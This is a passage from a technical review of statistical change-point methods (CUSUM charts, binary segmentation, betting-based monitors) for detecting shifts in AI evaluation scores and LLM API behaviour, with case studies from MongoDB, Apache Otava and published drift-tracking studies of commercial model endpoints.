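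In this example, the rule's 20-batch wait is too long, because the change marking the start of the dip would disappear before the team froze it. Letting the team freeze a change sooner if investigators have confirmed the alarm would solve this. Another drawback is that the search after a frozen change starts with a short baseline. With only ten batches at the current level, the statistic for a further two-point fall can never exceed 2.2σ. If the frozen change was false, the team has needlessly discarded good data.

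Yu and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the search restarts at each alarm and never returns to earlier data. This discards the batches between the estimated date of the change and the alarm. They prove that the loss is tolerable under their condition on κ²Δ/σ², with Δ now the shortest spacing between changes. The delay is then less than a quarter of Δ, so more than three-quarters of the batches at the current level are still to come when the search restarts. The restarts require a higher threshold, 4σ√(log(t/α)), to cover every possible starting point.

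### Methods designed for online use

*Page's CUSUM chart*, published in 1954, is the standard method when the team knows the old level and the change it is looking for. For a fall of size κ from a known mean μ₀, it starts at S₀ = 0 and computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (κ/σ²)(μ₀ − κ/2 − Xₜ)),

raising an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Each step adds the logarithm of how much more likely the new score is under the lower mean than under the old one. While the system is stable, the steps are negative on average and the chart keeps returning to zero. After the fall, they average κ²/(2σ²).

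*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of exp(h) on the average run length, so setting h = 5.9 gives at least 365 batches. For a six-point fall, the chart rises by 2.25 per batch and takes about three batches to reach the limit. For a two-point fall, it rises by 0.25 per batch and takes about 24. When both distributions are known, no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case expected delay.

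If the team sets κ for a six-point fall and the pass rate drops by only two points, the steps still average −0.75, so the chart will hardly ever signal. Setting κ for a two-point fall is safer, because the chart would still detect a six-point fall in about five batches. The usual advice is to set κ to the smallest change worth investigating. Detecting improvements as well requires a second chart.

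The *change-point model of statistical process control* doesn't need a known baseline. Hawkins and colleagues introduced it in 2003 for factories that couldn't run a long calibration period. After every observation, it computes the largest split statistic over the whole record, exactly as the first step of binary segmentation does. But it sets the threshold so that, if there has been no false alarm so far, the chance of one is the same at every step. For one false alarm in 365 batches on average, the threshold is about 3.4σ once monitoring is under way.

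It detects the six-point fall in three batches, as Page's chart does. It takes about 38 batches to detect a two-point fall that comes after 60 batches, compared with 24 for a chart that is given the old mean. If the fall comes after a year of stable data, it takes 25. Yu and colleagues' proven formula gives a constant threshold of 6.1σ for the same average run length, which again shows how much a team gains by calibrating instead of relying on a general bound.

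Monitoring procedures in econometrics start from a historical sample that the analyst assumes is stable. Chu and colleagues' procedures approximately control the false-alarm probability when that sample is large. In simulations by Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000), tests based on moving windows compared favourably with one of these procedures when the change came late. An average of all batches since monitoring began responds slowly to a late change. If a six-point fall comes after 100 monitored batches, ten low batches move the overall average by only two of its own standard errors, whereas the average of the last ten moves by 6.7 of its own.

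However, the baseline shouldn't move with the window. Song warns that the reference data and the current window no longer differ once both come from after the change. A team that compares each week with the previous month has about a month to notice a lasting fall before the comparison stops showing it.

### Betting against stability

A newer family of methods measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. Suppose a stable system fails 20% of items. A bettor starts with one unit of wealth, which is multiplied by 1.3 after each failure and by 0.925 after each pass. The expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.925 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain while the system is stable. If the failure rate rises to 26%, wealth grows about eightfold in a typical batch of 200 items.

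Since nobody knows when the change will come, a new bettor enters at every step with one unit, and the monitor adds up their wealth. It raises an alarm when the total M reaches 1/α. While the system is stable, the expected total at any stopping time is no larger than the expected number of bettors who have entered. The total at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the average run length is also at least 1/α. If one bettor enters per daily batch, α = 1/365 gives an average run length of at least a year.

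*E-detectors* (2022), by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, develops this idea into a general framework. The guarantee holds for any α, not just in a limit, and doesn't require independent or identically distributed data, but every bet must be fair given everything observed so far. If results carry over between batches, a bad day makes failures more likely the day after, and a bet based on the long-run rate of 20% is no longer fair. Betting therefore doesn't require a full model of the noise, but we still have to know what a stable system would be expected to do next.

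*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to text and images. Its monitor converts each observation into a list of numbers and finds the split that best separates earlier data from later data, using a version of the split statistic that handles several measurements at once. It then trains a classifier to tell the two sides apart and bets that the next observation will resemble the later side. A wrong split leads to poor bets, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the monitor chooses each bet before seeing the observation that settles it.

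The expected result of a bet comes from a calibration set collected while the system was stable. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as this set grows, and in their tests 30 examples were enough. The theorem assumes independent observations and doesn't include a rate of convergence.

They tried the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs, and clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at the University of California, San Francisco. The clinical stream covered 60 days on each side of a known model update. Adaptive monitors detected that update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure of change. In one version, a language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the data, which helped explain the alarm by showing that clinicians less often restructured the drafts or removed unnecessary content after the update.

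In the review data, a fixed monitor was slow even when given a description of the true change, which shows how hard it is to specify such a measure in advance. But the comparison used fixed measures of text and image similarity, not a chart of a well-chosen score. The result supports adaptive betting when a team doesn't know what might change in a deployment log, though a simpler method may do just as well for a pass rate on a fixed suite.

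The table compares the methods on falls that come after 60 stable batches. The delays are approximate and ignore noise. For Page's chart and for betting, they also assume the team has tuned the method to the actual size of the fall.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | What the team must know | Six-point fall | Two-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page's CUSUM chart | One in 365 batches on average | Old mean, σ, size of fall | 3 batches | 24 batches |
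| Change-point model | One in 365 batches on average | σ, or an estimate of it | 3 | 38 |
| Daily scan, constant threshold | 5% within a year | σ | 5 | About 90 |
| Daily scan, growing threshold | 5% over all time | σ | 8 | Usually never |
| Betting on each item | One in 365 batches on average | Old failure rate, size of fall | 3 | 24 |

The differences between the rows mostly reflect the strength of the guarantee and the amount of prior knowledge, so they don't show that one statistic is better than another.

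### An alarm first, then a date

An online rule can promptly flag a probable change. The team can then run binary segmentation on the batches before and after it to estimate when the change happened and check whether there was more than one.

If scores fall six points after batch 60, a change-point model might raise an alarm at batch 63. The team logs the alarm, checks the grader and harness, and starts testing extra items. A week or two later, the team runs binary segmentation on all the data since the last frozen change and compares the estimated date with the release log.

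After an alarm, the segmentation can report the best split as the date of the first change without testing again whether that change exists, because the online rule has already controlled the risk of a false alarm. Any further changes still have to pass a threshold. If the alarm was false, the reported date is meaningless, so important decisions still call for a fresh comparison of the old and new versions.

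The estimated date of a shift needs a margin of error. For a six-point fall, the error will usually be no more than a day or two. For a two-point fall, it can easily reach ten batches, so the auditor should consider every release within several weeks of the estimate.

In Xie's June 2026 proposal for language models, the operator could respond to an alarm by recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback, starting an audit, bringing in human reviewers or suspending the affected feature. Xie adds that a change may invalidate earlier statements about the system's uncertainty. If a team has established that answers marked "90% confident" are right 90% of the time, Xie would have it suspend that claim after an alarm and establish it again for the new behaviour. The proposal contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such alarms would be correct in practice.

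## What has been measured on real streams

No published study appears to have measured how often binary segmentation raises false alarms on batches of AI evaluation scores, or how late it detects real changes. Researchers have monitored language-model services for months, but with other alarm rules. The closest tests of the algorithm come from software companies, which have used a similar method to segment their performance test results since 2017.

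### Monitoring language-model services

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The comparison measured how much behaviour changed between known releases, but did not test whether an unannounced change had occurred. Phillips's DailyBench (2025) was closer to a monitoring stream. It tested five models four times a day on a shortened benchmark, but Phillips stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

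In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x" instead of a benchmark, ask for one token (a word or part of a word), and record the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these numbers slightly, even if the visible answer stays the same. About 23% of the endpoints (each one model served by one provider) that they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

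Log probabilities also vary between identical requests, because other users' requests and the choice of hardware affect the arithmetic. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over a group of responses. Its test statistic is the absolute difference between two groups' averages, averaged over all tokens. In tests on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, the statistic from an altered copy was larger than one from an unaltered model about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

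Most services don't return log probabilities. For those, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses *border inputs*, which are prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between two or more. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find border inputs, the researchers send single-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints.

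Both groups then monitored commercial services:

| | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 189, from 10 providers | 53 |
| Sampling | Hourly for over four months | Daily for 23 days |
| Statistic | Difference between the last 24 samples and the 24 before | Distance between three new answers and 50 reference answers, averaged over five prompts |
| Alarm rule | At least 12 standard deviations above the running mean, and above 1.0 | Below 0.5 for at least four days, then above it for as long |
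| Changes flagged | 37, on 29 endpoints | 8 |
| Changes confirmed | None | 1, by a public changelog |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks | $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.52 per endpoint on average |

Neither study tested binary segmentation. The log-probability rule is a moving sum with a bandwidth of 24 hours. It computes its running mean and standard deviation from the last 100 values of the statistic, which cover only about six days of data. Neighbouring values share 47 of their 48 samples, so the standard deviation is a rough estimate. A shift of 12 of these standard deviations therefore can't be compared with the multiples of σ in the earlier examples.

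The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody outside the providers knows when the services changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 flagged changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. One of them was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints produced no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, compared with about six expected at the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

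The confirmed change in the border-input study was large. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two other alarms, on DeepSeek endpoints at other providers, may reflect a similar substitution that Together AI had announced for its own service six days earlier.

The 0.5 limit makes this rule conservative. The distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If a stable model splits its answers evenly between two tokens, three new answers are on average 0.25 away from the reference and never more than 0.5, so a lasting false alarm is unlikely. But a change that only breaks the tie also gives a distance of 0.5, no higher than the limit, so the rule may miss small changes that show up in the answers to the border inputs. The rule also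 needs at least four days of data after a change, so it cannot flag one in the last few days of the record.

These probes show that something changed, but not whether answers got better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning fairly well, and such a small change may not matter to any user. Probes are still useful alongside an evaluation suite because they give the team a date that doesn't come from the evaluation scores. The team can then test for a shift at that date, as it would with a date from a release log, using a lower limit than a search over every date needs.

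### Binary segmentation on other model data

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied binary segmentation to a model's training history. They trained OPT, a language model designed by Meta, on 100 million words and saved copies between training steps 100 and 30,800. They tested each copy on 67 grammatical categories, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They tracked the difference in how unlikely the model rated the two kinds of sentence, and looked for the step at which that difference emerged. In 24 categories, the model assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training.

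They dated the changes in two ways. One was the largest difference between the mean gaps before and after a split, without the scaling factor that binary segmentation uses. The other was a function from the Python library ruptures that splits recursively and can detect any change in distribution. (The paper's results section names binary segmentation "or PELT", but a footnote specifies binary segmentation.)

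| Pattern | Categories | Average date, unscaled difference | Average date, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | step 7,351 | step 6,234 |
| Correct only late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods often disagree, and a likely reason is the missing scaling factor. Without it, the largest differences tend to fall near the ends of a record. In the categories that the model eventually got right, the unscaled dates ranged from step 350 to step 30,000, whereas all the ruptures dates lay between 3,450 and 9,750. The ruptures dates also take only five distinct values, perhaps because the library by default checks only every fifth point as a possible split.

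A training history also differs from a monitoring stream. The gap develops as the model learns, so fitting a step function may give a precise date to a gradual change. The researchers didn't measure false alarms, and detection delay was irrelevant because they had the complete history.

*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) uses binary segmentation, but to find where watermarked passages begin and end within a single text rather than to find shifts across evaluation batches. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to log monitoring, since it segments measurements from successive runs of a group of agents, but it uses PELT instead of binary segmentation. The study removes the trend first, which reduces the risk of reporting steady drift as a series of steps. It also interprets a boundary as a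 real shift in the group's behaviour only if a second measurement shows a matching change.

### Performance testing at MongoDB

Software companies face nearly the same statistical problem as AI evaluators. They run a fixed set of speed tests on each new version of a program, get a noisy result for each, and want to know which version made the program slower. The database company MongoDB originally raised an alert whenever a result differed by more than about 10% from the previous run, a run a week earlier or the last stable release.

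*The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports how many of these alerts were useful. Over five months the system opened 2,393 tickets. Engineers reduced them to 160 and judged 24, about 1% of the original tickets, to reflect a real change in the software's performance.

They replaced the fixed limit with *E-divisive means*, an algorithm published by Matteson and James in 2014. It uses the same recursion as binary segmentation but a different statistic. For n₁ results before a split and n₂ after it, the statistic is

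Q = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (2D₁₂ − D₁₁ − D₂₂),

where D₁₂ is the average absolute difference between a result before the split and one after it, and D₁₁ and D₂₂ are the average differences between results on the same side. If nothing changed, all three averages are about equal and the bracket is close to zero. For a small shift in the mean of normal data, Q is roughly C²/(σ√π), where C is the noise-free split statistic. The two algorithms should therefore choose similar splits in that case. E-divisive can also detect a change in spread that leaves the mean unchanged.

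The algorithm judges the largest Q with a permutation test, which shuffles the results many times. Daly and colleagues found that the algorithm handled independent noise well but not correlated noise, some of which came from their cloud providers.

In three months of production in 2019, the system reported 12,321 change points. Grouping them by software version left 178 items to review, of which 126 (71%) matched one of 79 distinct tickets. Grouping matters for AI evaluations too, because a single model update can shift dozens of metrics at once.

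The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 40% to 80%, based on a trial that sampled only ten change points. Four were clearly noise, four were unclear, and two were real changes that the old system had missed. The rate doesn't apply to all alerts, because the sample came only from change points that did not match an existing ticket. The 71% isn't the share of alerts caused by the software either, since a ticket can record a fault in the test or the machines. *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (Daly, 2021) traced only 28.57% of resolved tickets to code changes in one release cycle and 43.06% in the next.

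Alerts typically came five or six days after the change. The system required at least three results on each side of a split, and the statistic favours splits near the middle of long segments. The system also missed a slowdown that engineers fixed soon afterwards. Binary segmentation can also miss such short-lived changes because of masking.

MongoDB also ran *canary tests*, which measure the test machines and should give constant results whatever version is under test. They serve the same purpose as a frozen reference model in a deployment log. Daly tried to automatically discard and rerun any test that coincided with an unusual canary result. When the machines briefly became faster, the system flagged and repeated nearly every test, so that each ran at least three times, and the results hardly changed. The company eventually switched the system off. An AI evaluation team that automatically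 reruns a suite whenever its reference model scores oddly could waste money in the same way if the cause is a fault that lasts for days.

### Hunter and Apache Otava

*Hunter* (Fleming and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source tool that engineers at the database company DataStax built on MongoDB's code. DataStax gave the code to the Apache Software Foundation in 2024, and the tool is now called Apache Otava. *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (Ingo, 2025) reports that Netflix built a similar system and that Confluent adopted Hunter for nightly tests.

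Hunter's developers changed the algorithm because the shuffling was slow and made results vary between runs, and because some detected changes disappeared from the output as new data arrived. Ingo notes that every practical implementation he had seen used only 100 shuffles to save time. If the true p-value of a change is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 shuffles will match it, so two runs on the same data can reach opposite conclusions.

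Apache Otava's *Change Point Detection* documents three remedies:

- An ordinary t-test replaces the shuffling, so the same data always gives the same result.
- The algorithm searches overlapping windows of fixed length, typically 50 results, instead of the whole record.
- It first accepts candidates at a lenient significance level and then retests them at a strict one, so that it doesn't stop before reaching a change hidden by its neighbours.

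Otava also varies where the second of the two compared segments ends. This helps with the five-batch, six-point dip at batches 58 to 62, for which plain binary segmentation's statistic was only 0.94σ on 120 batches. In a window covering batches 26 to 75, Otava could compare batches 26 to 57 with batches 58 to 62, which gives 4.4σ on the scale of the split statistic.

An ordinary t-test is too lenient when the date it tests was chosen from the same scores, so a p-value threshold of 0.01 doesn't keep false positives to the roughly 1% that Otava's documentation suggests. If binary segmentation tested its best split this way, nearly a fifth of stable 120-batch records would produce a false change. Otava searches more widely, which gives noise even more chances to produce one. A team that adopts the tool for evaluation scores should first run it on simulated stable records and use the results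 to choose the threshold.

Computing time is no longer an obstacle. According to Ingo, successive improvements have made the code 18,000 to 300,000 times faster than the first version, and the time it takes to add a new result no longer grows with the length of the history.

### A direct test on performance data

*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about binary segmentation on real streams. It compared 12 methods on results from MongoDB, Oracle's GraalVM and the SAP HANA database. Performance engineers and researchers marked the changes they considered worth investigating, and the comparison used the 1,154 series that five people had marked. A reported change counted as correct if it was within five data points of a marked one.

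Binary segmentation did best overall with its default settings. It had a *precision* (the share of reported changes that were correct) of 94% and a *recall* (the share of marked changes that it found) of 83%. MongoDB's version of E-divisive also did well without tuning. It scored 0.86 on the F₁ measure, which combines precision and recall, compared with an average of 0.70 for all methods.

The 94% is a generous estimate, because a reported change counted as correct if any of the five people had marked a point nearby. Of the 5,815 distinct points that at least one person marked, only 3,286 had a second person's support. The five people were also marking what looked like changes on a chart rather than faults that engineers later confirmed.

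The data may have suited the plain algorithm because the series had few changes that could cancel one another. Each person marked an average of 1.1 to 3.2 changes per series, depending on the company. On the GraalVM series, which had the fewest, the best method can report at most one change. An AI product with frequent updates and rollbacks would be a harder test. Costa and colleagues also observed that several methods reported too many changes in series where people saw none, and they don't list binary segmentation among the methods that handled such series notably well.

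Tuning raised the average F₁ score from 0.70 to 0.90, but the researchers chose the best settings for each series using the human marks. They present 0.90 as an upper limit because a monitoring team wouldn't have those marks in advance. In a separate analysis, the length of a series was the best predictor of the methods' accuracy, followed by its autocorrelation. The autocorrelation result is consistent with the false alarms expected from correlated batches, although the analysis can't establish a cause.

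Costa and colleagues gave every method the complete record, so they did not measure detection delay or the false alarms that accumulate when a team reruns the analysis every day. They suggest rerunning the methods as new results arrive, but they did not test how well that works.

### What a serving fault would look like

The infrastructure faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025 show why detection delay matters. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

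The table below shows how visible such a fault would be in daily scores. The figures are calculated from the running example and do not reconstruct Anthropic's own evaluations. They assume 200 items a day, 60 stable batches before the fault, and a daily analysis with the 4.2σ threshold, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% over a year. Each cell gives the fall in the overall pass rate and the number of batches before the noise-free statistic reaches the threshold.

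| Share of requests affected | Affected answers all fail | Their pass rate drops to 0.40 | Their pass rate drops to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12.8 points, 1 batch | 6.4 points, 4 batches | 1.6 points, not within a year |
| 5% | 4.0 points, 11 batches | 2.0 points, 86 batches | 0.5 points, never |
| 1% | 0.8 points, never | 0.4 points, never | 0.1 points, never |

A suite of this size can easily miss a fault that affects few requests or makes answers only slightly worse. If a fault halves the pass rate on 1% of requests, the team would need about 12,000 items a day to detect the fall within 20 days. The team would do better to record which server handled each request and compare pass rates between servers.

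The calculation also assumes that the fault affects each item independently. Chauvin and colleagues mention routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Suppose such an error affects the whole evaluation run on 16% of days and halves the pass rate on those days. The average fall is still 6.4 points, but about one day in six scores near 0.40 and the rest look normal. There is a 30% chance that the first week contains no bad day. Long averages become unreliable because the daily score now has a standard deviation of about 15 points. A scan of short intervals would flag the first bad day, but that day might look like an isolated outlier. Spreading each day's items over many separate sessions would make it more likely that every batch includes some affected requests.

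Waiting until after the repair to run binary segmentation can make a fall harder to detect, because the later normal batches mask it. If a 3.2-point fall began after 46 normal batches and lasted for 28, the noise-free statistic would be 4.7σ on the day of the repair but only 2.3σ after another 46 normal batches.

Anthropic's report on three changes to Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026 is the closest recent counterpart. A log-probability probe sent directly to the model would probably have missed a change made only to the surrounding product. A tracker that runs the product itself could have detected one, but only slowly if its samples were small. The public tracker with 50 tasks a day has batch noise of about 7 points, judging by the daily change required for statistical significance. It would take about six weeks to detect a six-point fall at the 4.2σ threshold, given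 60 stable days beforehand.
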